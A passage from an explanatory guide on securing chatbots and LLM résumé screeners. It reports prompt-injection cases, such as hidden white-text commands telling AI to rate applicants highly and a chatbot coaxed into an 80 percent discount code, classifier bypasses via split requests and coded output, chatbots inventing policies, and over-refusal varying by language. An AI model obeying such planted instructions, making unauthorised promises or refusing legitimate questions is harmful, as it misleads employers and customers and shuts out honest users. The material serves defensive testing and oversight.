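1. The model chooses a topic from a fixed list, in this case visa sponsorship.
2. Ordinary software finds the answer that the employer approved for that vacancy.
3. The chatbot displays that text without rewording it.
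4. If no topic fits, or the employer has supplied no answer, the software offers to pass the question to a recruiter.

The chatbot can no longer invent a policy, whether a user is trying to manipulate it or asking an honest question. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, which makes programming software, told a customer that each subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed, and a co-founder had to correct the claim publicly, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* recounts.

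The model can still choose the wrong topic and give a correct answer to a different question. The approved text can also be wrong or out of date. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot's mistake may have come from a scripted answer. According to Edelstein, BMW Toronto's error began with an employee's miscommunication. Looking up the price in a database would not have helped if someone had entered the loan balance as the price.

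Writing good answers takes a lot of work. Andrew Moorhouse, a customer-service specialist, told CX Foundation about a bank whose contact centre relied on 15,000 internal articles. The bank had 50 of its best agents spend three months rewriting the answers, which is about 12 years of work for one person. A small employer needs far fewer answers, but someone has to update them whenever a salary, deadline or policy changes. Fixed answers also handle unusual circumstances badly, and those are often why people contact support.

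### Classifiers for questions and answers

An input classifier checks the user's message and can block it before the model replies. An output classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. Both resemble the injection detectors used on documents, but here they check the subject of the conversation or any promises in the reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results for the first version of Anthropic's classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

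Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that split requests and coded output could get past that version. They replaced it with a classifier that reads each reply together with the question, which makes coded language easier to recognise. People paid to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. With so few cases, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A version of the new design that uses less computation had a similar rate over another 569,000 queries, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

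The final system uses a cascade to reduce the cost, as hireEZ's résumé detector does. Its first stage is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its reply. The whole system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past it, nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

These classifiers detect content related to weapons, so they don't protect an operator against unauthorised discounts or requests for free programming. The operator has to build or buy a classifier for its own subject. If it uses a commercial model, it usually can't see the model's internal numbers, so it would need a separate classifier and have to pay for each check.

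Its false alarm rate will probably exceed 0.05 percent as well, because few customers ask anything close to a question about nerve gas, but many ask questions at the edge of a chatbot's job. A candidate's question about buses to the workplace might be off topic by a strict definition, yet the answer could decide whether they take the job. At 100,000 conversations a month, a false alarm rate of 0.05 percent would wrongly block 50 conversations, and a rate of 1 percent would block 1,000.

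Ordinary code can catch some pricing errors by holding back any reply with an amount of money that doesn't match the operator's records. It would miss a promise without a number, such as free repairs for life, and the customer has to wait during the check.

### Limits on spending and agreements

Limiting the length of a conversation reduces how many tokens one person can use. If a normal support chat uses 3,000 tokens and a programming session uses 300,000, one programmer costs as much as 100 customers. A limit of 15,000 tokens reduces that to at most five. Customers with complicated problems may also reach the limit, so the chatbot should then offer to transfer them to a person and save the conversation.

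People can get around such limits by starting new chats, so the operator also needs limits per account or connection and a cap on total spending. However, a few heavy users could use up the spending cap and leave everyone else without a chatbot. Limits per connection can also shut out honest people who share one, for example at a library or a job centre.

The operator can also deny the chatbot the power to finalize agreements. Chipotle's Ava Cado sends job offers only to candidates whom people have selected, according to Fortune, so a candidate who talks it into approving them still shouldn't get an offer. After its dispute, BMW Toronto decided to have only human employees buy back cars. This slows service, since customers have to wait for a person even when the deal is routine.

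A chatbot without that power can still make promises. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a February 2026 case, based on a Reddit post by the owner of a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to raise a discount to 80 percent. The chatbot produced a code, which the checkout rejected. The customer then paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

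The checkout worked correctly, but the owner still had a dispute to settle. Hinojosa argues that a business should be bound by its chatbot under the doctrine of apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do. On this view, a standard disclaimer shouldn't protect the business, because the chatbot's messages come through an official channel. The argument is stronger for a customer who was offered a discount than for one who spent an hour pressing the chatbot for one. In hiring, a candidate who reads "you've got the job" might resign from their current job before a recruiter notices the mistake. The operator therefore has to control what the chatbot writes about offers as well as what actions it can take.

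### Refusing ordinary questions

Over-blocking is when these controls turn away people with legitimate questions. In 2025, a chatbot at the bank Virgin Money objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin", according to CX Foundation. That mistake was easy to spot because the customer posted it online. Most people who get an unhelpful refusal probably leave, and an operator that counts only blocked attacks won't learn about them.

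Refusal rates can also vary by language. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, Mistral accepted 73 percent of legitimate questions in English but only 49 percent in Hindi. It also refused more of the disguised off-topic questions in Hindi, 97 percent compared with 76 percent in English. An operator that looked only at the disguised questions would conclude that the chatbot was safer in Hindi, and would miss that it also refused more legitimate questions.

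Qwen-3 235B, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost as many legitimate questions in Hindi as in English, so a large gap between languages isn't inevitable. An operator should compare refusal rates in every language it offers. Ava Cado, for example, launched in English, Spanish, French and German. Lei and colleagues did not test dialects, spelling mistakes or messages that mix two languages. A candidate who writes in one of these ways could find it harder to get an interview for reasons unrelated to the job, so the operator also needs to test examples of how its own users write.

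### Handing the conversation to a person

Beauchamp had contacted DPD about a missing parcel. According to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, the chatbot couldn't find any information about the parcel, pass the conversation to a person or give the call centre's number. Beauchamp started experimenting only after that. A working handover to a person would have helped with the parcel and might have prevented the episode.

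Complaints about chatbots are rising rapidly in the Netherlands, where two regulators told DutchNews.nl (2026) that the lack of human contact is among consumers' biggest frustrations. Spain is making access to a person a legal requirement through a law that generally applies from 27 December 2026. Companies won't be able to use answering machines or similar devices as their only customer service, which would probably cover chatbots. Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026) explains that customers who ask for personal service by telephone must get it within three minutes in at least 95 percent of cases. The law covers large companies that sell to consumers, as well as providers of basic services such as energy, transport and banking, whatever their size. It doesn't give job candidates the same right.

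Handover is the most expensive of these controls to run because it needs trained staff, and stricter blocking sends them more work. If a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month and hands over 5 percent, at ten minutes each, staff spend about 83 hours a month on them. At 15 percent, they spend 250 hours. The chatbot can save some of that time by collecting an order number or a candidate's name first, as long as people can skip the questions. The employee who takes over needs to see the full conversation, because a summary written by the model could leave out a promise the chatbot made.

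## Testing the feature and watching it in use

The results described so far come from other companies' models, prompts and documents, so an operator has to test its own feature to know how well it resists manipulation. Several research teams have published test sets or code that the operator can use as a starting point.

### Honest résumés and manipulated copies

The basic test compares a set of honest résumés with a manipulated copy of each. The copies differ from the originals only in the added text, so any difference in results comes from that text or from chance. Mu and colleagues have published a set that pairs real LinkedIn profiles with job postings. Barach's set uses artificial résumés, so it contains no real person's data. Neither set is suitable for testing an assistant that can send email or look up records. For those assistants, NIST's *Technical Blog* describes a free version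 of AgentDojo with added tests for mass data theft, phishing and running malicious programs.

The operator runs both versions of each résumé with the defence switched on and off, and runs the honest ones twice.

| Run | Compared with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated copy, defence off | Honest résumé, defence off | Attack success without the defence |
| Manipulated copy, defence on | Honest résumé, defence on | Attack success with the defence |
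| Honest résumé, defence on | Honest résumé, defence off | False rejections |
| Honest résumé, second run | Honest résumé, first run, same settings | Changes due to chance |

In the second row, both runs need the defence on. Otherwise a defence that lowers everyone's score would appear to stop attacks.

The operator also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Barach counts an attack as successful if the model obeys the injected command, if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict moves up to the most favourable class. The 10-point margin keeps small random changes out of the count. If a platform shortlists everyone above a fixed score, it should also count even a small rise that takes a candidate above that score.

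Testers should put the added text in several places. When Mu and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini their anti-cheating rule, attacks succeeded 2.1 percent of the time at the end of the résumé but 16.8 percent of the time at the start of the "About" section. An operator that tested only the end would have overestimated how well the rule worked.

Testers should submit files through the same upload form that real applicants use, on a copy of the system that can't contact candidates. The published résumé tests mostly don't cover how a system handles uploaded files. Barach's set includes web-page markup but no PDFs, Roy and colleagues left text extraction out of their study, and Mu's and Baxi's teams gave the models text directly. An operator can test this step with files that its own detector has flagged, because they contain tricks that real applicants used.

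It helps to save the text after each stage. If a hidden command has no effect, the saved copies show whether the extraction tool dropped it, a filter removed it, or the model received it but didn't follow it. An operator that doesn't know the extraction tool was dropping hidden commands may later replace the tool and lose its only working defence.

### Telling an effect from chance

Suppose the label rises for 24 of 300 manipulated copies, a success rate of 8 percent. If it also rises for 21 of the 300 unaltered résumés when the operator scores them again, the attack probably had no effect.

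Baxi and colleagues found that when one of the less experienced candidates added the sentence of praise, GPT-4o-mini ranked that candidate higher in 6.8 percent of trials. But the average change was −0.044 places, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Reporting the average change, or the number of falls beside the number of rises, keeps readers from mistaking the rises for an overall gain.

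Tests need repeated runs even when the model's temperature is set to zero. Roy and colleagues ran every résumé 20 times at that setting to allow for variation between answers. In a ranking test, the operator should also shuffle the résumés each time and vary how many contain injected text, since the injection gives less of an advantage when many résumés contain it.

Baxi and colleagues discarded any answer that wasn't a complete, valid ranking. That is reasonable in an experiment about rankings, but an operator should count these failures. In a live service, each one leaves applicants without a result, and an injection that breaks the output would otherwise be missing from the statistics.

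### Ordinary accuracy

A test report needs to include accuracy on ordinary applications as well as attack success and false rejections, because a screener that gives everyone the same score would resist every attack. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses pairs of résumés that differ by one, two or three relevant qualifications, and reports how often the model chooses the clearly better-qualified candidate. Larger and newer models did better, but none was perfect, and all did worse when the résumés were more alike. The study recommends such an audit for every commercial hiring tool that uses a language model.

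Pairs with a single difference are probably the most useful, because applicants for the same job often have similar qualifications. They also show whether the feature's output is too coarse to reflect a small difference. When Roy and colleagues removed one required qualification, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the candidate as often as before for all 14 jobs, but its scores out of 100 fell for 11 of them. A test that records only the final decision would not show that removing the qualification had affected the model's scores.

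### How many attempts are enough

An operator might want to show that attacks succeed less than 1 percent of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts would be

0.99ⁿ.

If attacks succeed 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no successes falls below 5 percent at 299 attempts. About 300 attempts without a success are therefore enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is below 1 percent, which matches the rule of three. If one attempt succeeds, the test needs about 473 attempts to support the same claim.

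The test is strict, since a feature with a true attack success rate of 0.5 percent meets the target but has a 78 percent chance of at least one successful attack in 300 attempts. If the operator then changes the prompt, the next test needs new cases, because a change that stops those 300 attacks may not stop others. The operator should set some cases aside for later tests and never use them for tuning.

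The attempts also have to be independent, so repeating one sentence in one résumé 300 times doesn't count as 300 attempts. The calculation can be far off if they aren't independent. In NIST's experiment with an older Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacks with five different goals succeeded 57 percent of the time on average with one try each, and 80 percent with 25 tries each. If every try had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked. Some attacks must therefore have worked often and others hardly ever, and repeating the ones that rarely worked gained little.

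The 300 attempts should therefore use different résumés, jobs, wordings and positions. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like those in the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, treat performance on a fixed set of test items as a measurement in its own right and warn that some common calculations misstate the uncertainty. Testing the same 30 résumés ten times each gives a precise figure for those 30, but a much less reliable estimate for the next applicant.

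### One leak or a share of bad decisions

A rate below 1 percent may still be far too high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is about 92 percent. A feature could therefore meet the 1 percent target and still be very likely to fail at least once during a busy week.

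For data theft, that first success is enough, because the attacker then has the candidate database even if the other 499 attempts failed. To keep the chance of any leak in 500 attempts below 5 percent, the success rate would have to be no higher than about 0.01 percent. Showing a rate that low would take roughly 30,000 test attempts without a success, and attackers might still find a method the test left out. It is more practical to remove the assistant's access to the data, or its means of sending data out, and then test that the restriction holds.

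An operator should report results separately for each attacker goal. NIST found that success rates varied widely between goals, and that even a low rate for stealing large amounts of data was a serious risk. An average would combine that rate with the rates for harmless outcomes, such as an unwanted email with nothing private in it.

In a ranking, each successful manipulation distorts a limited number of decisions, so the share of distorted decisions is the more useful figure. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them manipulate their résumés, and 20 of those get onto a 200-person shortlist because of it. Those 20 are 0.2 percent of applicants but 10 percent of the shortlist, and they have displaced up to 20 honest applicants. The operator should report the percentage of the shortlist, because the employer interviews people from it.

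### Why a new model or prompt needs a new test

With Mu and colleagues' anti-cheating rule, about 12 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o Mini and about 46 percent against the full GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. An operator that switched from the older model to the newer one but relied on its old test results would have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of nearly four.

A more capable model isn't reliably safer in other settings either. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The number of successes differed sharply between models, but was not consistently lower for the more capable ones.

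Changing the model can also alter who gets shortlisted even without an attack. Roy and colleagues identified the score that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An operator that kept a cutoff of 60 when switching from MiniMax to DeepSeek would pass many candidates whom DeepSeek would reject.

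Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness as a property of the whole configuration. A change to the prompt, the output format, the screening rules or the permissions can also invalidate the evidence behind an earlier approval. The operator should add the extraction tool and the reasoning setting to that list. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so using a fixed version is safer where the provider offers one.

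Running the full test after every small edit may cost too much, so the operator can run a quick check of 30 attacks after each edit and the full test before each release. The quick check has a 96 percent chance of catching a change that lets 10 percent of attacks through, but only a 26 percent chance of catching one that lets 1 percent through. Barach's software includes an automatic check that blocks a change unless the defence still cuts attack success by at least 95 percent. It uses a simulated model by default, so the operator has to connect its real model to learn how that model behaves.

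### Reading a vendor's figures

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. A low attack success rate from a vendor therefore shows how the product handled the attacks in the vendor's test, but is weak evidence of how it would handle attackers who study it first.

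Before relying on such a figure, a buyer should find out:

- whether the testers knew how the defence worked and could change their attacks after seeing the results
- how many different attacks they used, and how many tries they made with each
- which version of the model and the product they tested
- how many honest inputs the product rejected in the same test

A vendor that reports no successful attacks in 50 attempts has ruled out only success rates above about 6 percent. If the vendor tested only fixed attacks from a public collection, the product may have been trained on those same attacks. This overlap has made some injection classifiers look much better than they were.

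How much this matters depends on the feature. A test with fixed attacks is weak evidence of a public chatbot's security, because users can change their wording after each refusal. For a résumé screener, a test based on the tricks applicants use is more informative, at least until someone publishes a better trick.

### Keeping records that allow a second look

Testing covers only the attacks that the operator thought of, so the operator also needs to watch the feature in use. This requires records detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each decision later. For a résumé screener, the record should include the original file, the extracted text, the complete prompt, the exact versions of the model and software, the raw answer and the final result. Baxi and colleagues kept the full prompts and raw answers for every round of their experiment, along with the order of the résumés. An assistant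 with tools also needs a record of every action it took or tried to take, including those that the software refused.

When a new trick becomes known, the operator can search its archive for earlier cases and score those applicants again. It can also rerun a fixed set of honest résumés every week. If their scores shift although the operator hasn't changed anything, the provider may have updated the model.

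If the operator uses a language model to summarise these records, they belong in its inventory of inputs, because they contain untrusted text.

### Could inconsistent reasons serve as an alarm?

In Roy and colleagues' tests, the model's justification went wrong every time an attack reversed its decision. The table compares those cases with attacks that left the decision unchanged, and counts only problems that were absent from the run without an attack.

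| Model | Reversed decisions with a new problem | Unchanged decisions with a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 42 of 42 | 5 of 491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 of 24 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 19 of 19 | 0 of 392 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 609 |
| All four | 93 of 93 | 8 of 2,098 |

This looks like an almost perfect alarm largely because the definition of a problem comes close to guaranteeing a score of 93 out of 93. Roy and colleagues looked for conflicts between the decision, the stated reasons and the evidence in the résumé, though they don't give a detailed rule for classifying them. The candidate's qualifications were the same in both runs, so if the first decision was right, the reversed one had to be wrong, and the model could only defend it with false reasons or contradict itself.

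An operator also can't repeat this comparison on most live applications, because it has no unaltered copy of the résumé. Improper requests from recruiters are an exception, because the software can run the same résumé again without the request and compare the answers.

For other cases, software can check whether the decision follows from the reasons. This would catch a model that shortlists a nurse while reporting that the required licence is missing, but not one that also changes the licence from "not met" to "met". Roy and colleagues don't report how many of the 93 cases were of each kind, so we don't know what share this simpler check would catch. If ordinary code already makes the decision from the model's labels, the decision and labels can't conflict, so the check finds nothing.

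False alarms would be a problem too. If the rate of eight in 2,098 (about 0.4 percent) held for ordinary résumés, 100,000 of them would set off about 380 false alarms. If 100 of those résumés contained commands and about 4 percent of the commands worked, as in Roy and colleagues' tests, only about four decisions would have been reversed. The estimate is rough because the researchers measured false alarms only on cases with an attempted attack.

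The simpler check is still worth running because it takes almost no effort. An applicant whose result contradicts the explanation given for it deserves a second look, whatever the cause. But a lack of alarms is poor evidence that nobody has manipulated the screener.

### Checking cases that raised no alarm

Someone also has to review cases that no detector flagged. Sampling randomly from all of them is the only fair way to estimate what the detectors miss, but it finds successful manipulation slowly. In the earlier example, suppose the 20 manipulated résumés on the shortlist had raised no alarm. A random sample of 30 from all 10,000 applications would have about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 97 percent for a random sample of 30 from the 200 on the shortlist.

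It makes sense to take both samples and keep their results separate. The reviewer should compare the page with the extracted text, then check whether the résumé supports the model's assessment. The second check can catch visible manipulation as well as ordinary mistakes. The sample should also include some rejected applications, because honest people turned away by a defence won't appear on the shortlist.

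### Reports from outside

Outsiders discovered many of the failures described earlier, including the leak in Slack and DPD's swearing chatbot. An operator should publish an address where outsiders can report problems and name someone with the authority to switch the feature off. Recruiters need a quick way to report a score or summary that doesn't fit the résumé, preferably from the screen where they see it.

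After confirming a report, the operator should search its records for similar cases. It should also add the example to its test set, to catch any later change that brings the weakness back. Reports are more useful for finding problems in chatbots than in rankings, because a customer can screenshot a strange reply, while an applicant who lost a place to a manipulated résumé sees only a rejection.

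## Deciding what happens to a flagged applicant and who is responsible

When a detector flags a résumé, the employer learns that the file contains text a reader would probably miss. The employer still doesn't know who put the text there, whether they did so on purpose, or whether the applicant can do the job, and some flagged applicants will be honest.

### Four possible responses

| Response | Advantage | Problem |
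|---|---|---|
| Reject the applicant | Cheap, and may deter others | Punishes people for text that a template or agency added |
| Remove the hidden text and assess the rest | An honest applicant loses almost nothing | Someone who tries to cheat risks nothing |
| Ask the applicant | Can reveal an innocent cause | Takes time, and a dishonest applicant can lie |
| Pass the file to a recruiter | A person can consider the job and the circumstances | Works only if the recruiter has the time and information to judge |

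An employer can combine these by ranking every résumé with the hidden text removed and investigating a flag only if the applicant reaches the shortlist. At the rates measured at hireEZ, 10,000 résumés would produce about 128 flags, and investigating each for ten minutes would take 21 hours. If flagged applicants reach a 200-person shortlist as often as everyone else, only about three would need investigating, which would take half an hour.

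The weakness of this plan is that most people who hide text are never asked about it, and they gain whenever the software fails to remove it. But automatic rejection at the same rates would turn away about 18 honest people in every 10,000, and none of them would know why.

The Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* advises employers not to let AI reject applicants by itself. It says that employers who find an injection should stop the affected process, preserve the evidence, and work out what the AI disclosed, changed or recommended. For a screener that ranks ten résumés in one prompt, that means also re-ranking the other nine.

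### Dishonest applicants or bad screening

Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job, according to People Matters. The text instructed AI systems to rate the applicant as highly qualified regardless of credentials. A compliance officer has to follow rules when nobody is looking, so Lee had good reason to treat the text as evidence about the applicant's suitability. Recruiters who reject such applicants can also point out that everyone else on the list competed without hidden instructions.

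Other people in the industry put more of the blame on employers. Sarah Franklin, chief executive of the HR software company Lattice, said that candidates see hiring as a "black box", which encourages them to experiment. The recruiter Deepali Vyas argues in a column excerpted in MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026) that hiring systems reward people who can talk to machines over people who can do the work. According to HRreview, some recruiters see hidden prompts as a sign of ingenuity.

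This is a good argument for changing the screening, for instance by telling applicants what the software assesses. It is a weaker excuse for an applicant who cheats, because the other applicants face the same opaque screening and may lose an interview to that person.

What the applicant hid also matters. Suppose someone has years of experience with a database and hides the word "SQL" because a keyword filter might not recognise the product's name. The claim is true, and the employer could let the applicant add it to the visible page. An invented nursing licence is more serious, and so is a command to rank the applicant first. The recruiter can't tell these cases apart if the detector reports only "hidden text found".

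Employers can avoid some disputes by stating the rule on the application form. The rule should cover any text a reader can't see, because most applicants who manipulate résumés hide skills or similar content, not commands. An applicant could reasonably argue that a ban on "prompt injection" doesn't cover a hidden list of skills.

### A flag caused by a template

Suppose a hospital is hiring a ward administrator, and one applicant uses a free résumé template. The template's designer left sample skills (budgeting, project management, Excel) in white text in the footer, and the applicant never notices them. The detector flags the file, a language model labels the hidden text as manipulation, and the software sends a standard rejection.

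A fair procedure would have given the hospital several chances to catch the mistake:

1. The software scores the résumé again without the hidden line. If the score stays the same, the line gave the applicant no advantage.
2. The operator searches its archive for the same line and finds it in 40 résumés from unrelated people.
3. A recruiter looks at the page with the hidden text highlighted and sees a generic list in the footer.
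4. The recruiter sends the applicant the text and asks how it got there. The applicant names the template, and the recruiter downloads it to check.
5. A second person has to approve any rejection based on the flag.
6. The operator records the template, so that the next applicant who uses it doesn't have to explain it again.

The archive search cannot clear an applicant by itself, because people also copy tricks from each other. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports nearly identical commands in papers by different researchers. Shared text shows only that the files have a common source. Downloading the template settles whether the text came from it, though an applicant could still have chosen the template for its hidden text.

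Something similar happened at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026. The organisers had hidden prompts in the papers they sent out, to catch reviewers who gave the papers to a chatbot. Sören Auer, a reviewer, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the prompts visible. He rejected the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He withdrew the flag after finding prompts in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit. The operator can compare a flagged résumé with others in the same way, but a recruiter who sees only that résumé cannot.

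Another conference, ICLR, had unreliable flags that year. Its software looked for references to publications that don't exist but wrongly flagged some real ones, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. ICLR (2026) reports that at least three people reviewed each flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and that authors could appeal. An appeal after rejection is less useful in hiring because someone else may already have the job, so the employer should ask the applicant about the flag before rejecting them.

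### What conferences decided about hidden prompts

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. Some reviewers now use chatbots for this, often against the rules. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions to those chatbots in their papers. Lin found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. There were probably more, because authors could hide a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

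One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the prompt as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects that defence because a trap doesn't need to benefit the author. A neutral trap could have told the chatbot to review a different paper, but all of these prompts asked for praise or acceptance. Lin calls the prompts a "questionable research practice", which is a milder term than "misconduct" and avoids assumptions about each author's intentions.

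The conference ICML went further in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), calling a hidden prompt scientific misconduct if it is meant to get a favourable review from a language model. ICML's reviewers were not allowed to use such models, but it did not accept that as an excuse. It compared the author to someone who offers a reviewer a bribe that the reviewer isn't supposed to take. By the same reasoning, an applicant can't justify a hidden command by saying that the employer should have had a person read the résumé.

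ICLR's *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026* treats a hidden prompt in a submitted paper as attempted collusion. If the prompt works and the reviewer submits the resulting praise, the author and the reviewer are both accountable, because the reviewer is responsible for whatever the model wrote. An employer is in much the same position as that reviewer. It can blame the applicant for the hidden text, but it is still responsible for choosing to rely on the score.

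Some of these rules did not exist when authors began hiding prompts. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected for "scientific misconduct", although the conference's policies did not explicitly forbid the prompt. The author had added it without consulting the co-authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now bans prompt injection and allows the conference to reject every submission by the same author, even if some co-authors knew nothing about it.

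ICML was also strict with reviewers. In 2026 it let some reviewers use AI for limited purposes and banned others from using it. To check on the second group, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews by 506 people broke the conference's ban on LLM use. A person checked every flagged review. The conference removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers. This method caught mainly careless people, since anyone who knew about the hidden text could remove it or delete the phrases it produced in the review.

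Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review. About 14 of every 100 résumés that hireEZ's cheaper detector flagged had not been manipulated. ICML therefore had much better evidence for a severe penalty than an employer gets from a résumé flag.

Penalties can also extend beyond the organization that imposed them. ICML keeps the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences on request. If a hiring platform shared its flags between employers in the same way, an applicant could lose out on dozens of jobs because of one bad template. The safer default is to apply a flag only to the application that caused it.

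### The Connecticut court filing

In August 2026 news sites reported that a man suing a weight-loss company in Connecticut had hidden instructions to AI in a court filing. In *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 404 Media describes downloading the filings from the court's website and finding the hidden text, and the judge's decision of 6 August confirms the report.

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, filed a motion on 24 July that contained tiny white text telling any AI system to agree with him. His next filing contained part of that instruction. The court noticed unusual white space on the pages and ordered him to explain. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, write that Judge Walter Spader spotted it while reading on paper.

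Some coverage of the case is more dramatic than the record. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* adds in its headline that Elliott responded by hiding more. The additional hidden text was jokes and a link to a video, and the judge agreed that these were not attempts to influence a ruling. The original instruction had no effect because the court doesn't use AI to review filings, but the judge still punished Elliott for the attempt.

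Elliott said he was auditing the court. He told 404 Media that either no AI read the instruction, or an AI read it and the audit succeeded. He did not mention that an AI might obey it and give the court a misleading summary. Lin's objection to the authors' "trap" applies here too, since Elliott could have run an honest audit without asking for a favourable result.

The judge withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically but did not fine Elliott or dismiss the case. Elliott has to bring paper documents to the clerk's office instead. According to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), the judge considered this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the problem. An employer could similarly ask a flagged applicant to type their details into a plain form, which keeps the applicant under consideration and leaves nowhere to hide instructions.

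Connecticut's court rule on AI dealt with unreliable model output, so it did not cover the manipulated input in this case. The judge relied instead on the court's inherent authority and on the good-faith certification that everyone makes when filing. An employer has no such authority over applicants, which is another reason to put a certification on the application form.

The law firm Alston & Bird thinks this is the first time an American court has punished someone for trying to manipulate a court's AI. A Brazilian court had already fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction in a petition.

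### Whether an applicant's hidden text is fraud

Neither court case involved a job applicant, and Judge Spader treated Elliott's conduct as an abuse of the filing process. The cases therefore don't establish that hidden text in a résumé is fraud, and no court appears to have ruled that it is.

In many legal systems, fraud requires a false statement of fact, made dishonestly, that another person relied on. A hidden claim to hold a degree the applicant never earned is a false statement of fact, but a hidden command to rank the applicant first isn't, though it may be dishonest. The most common résumé manipulation might therefore fit the definition better than hidden commands, which get most of the attention. It would still be hard to prove that the employer relied on a line nobody read, unless records show that the line changed the score.

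An employer usually doesn't need to prove fraud to turn someone down. It needs a reason that is lawful and that it applies consistently.

### When human review helps

Lawyers at Mintz call meaningful human review the most important safeguard for employers. It worked in the Connecticut case, where a person looked at the page, noticed something odd and investigated. But it can fail if reviewers rely on AI themselves. At ICML, 51 expert reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had apparently used it in more than half of their reviews.

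Workload is a likely reason. Lin cites research suggesting that AI had substantially altered between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences. Reviews with altered sentences were more common close to deadlines, and their reviewers were less confident. A recruiter with 500 applications has a similar workload and, unlike those ICML reviewers, is allowed to use the model's recommendation.

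Nathalia Aryani, an HR director, told Business Insider that recruiters often work through applications in batches and stop when they have enough good candidates, People Matters reports. She gave this as a reason why hidden prompts may not help. But if software has sorted the applications, stopping early favours anyone whose hidden prompt moved them up the list.

A recruiter who sees only a score of 91 and an "approve" button has no basis for disagreeing. Review is more useful if the recruiter sees the original page, the extracted text and the evidence for each requirement, and writes down an opinion before seeing the model's. The recruiter also needs enough time and the authority to overrule the model. Reading 10,000 applications for five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, so an employer can realistically do this only for the shortlist, flagged files and a sample of rejections.

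One way to test whether recruiters are paying attention is to add 20 practice cases in which the model's recommendation is clearly wrong. If recruiters correct 15 of them, the review is catching many of the errors, but if they correct only two, the model is in effect making the decisions. Counting how often recruiters overrule the model on real applicants doesn't show whether they are paying attention, because the model may usually be right.

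### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act classes systems meant to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not tools that profile people, so a résumé ranker is unlikely to be exempt. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on the classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

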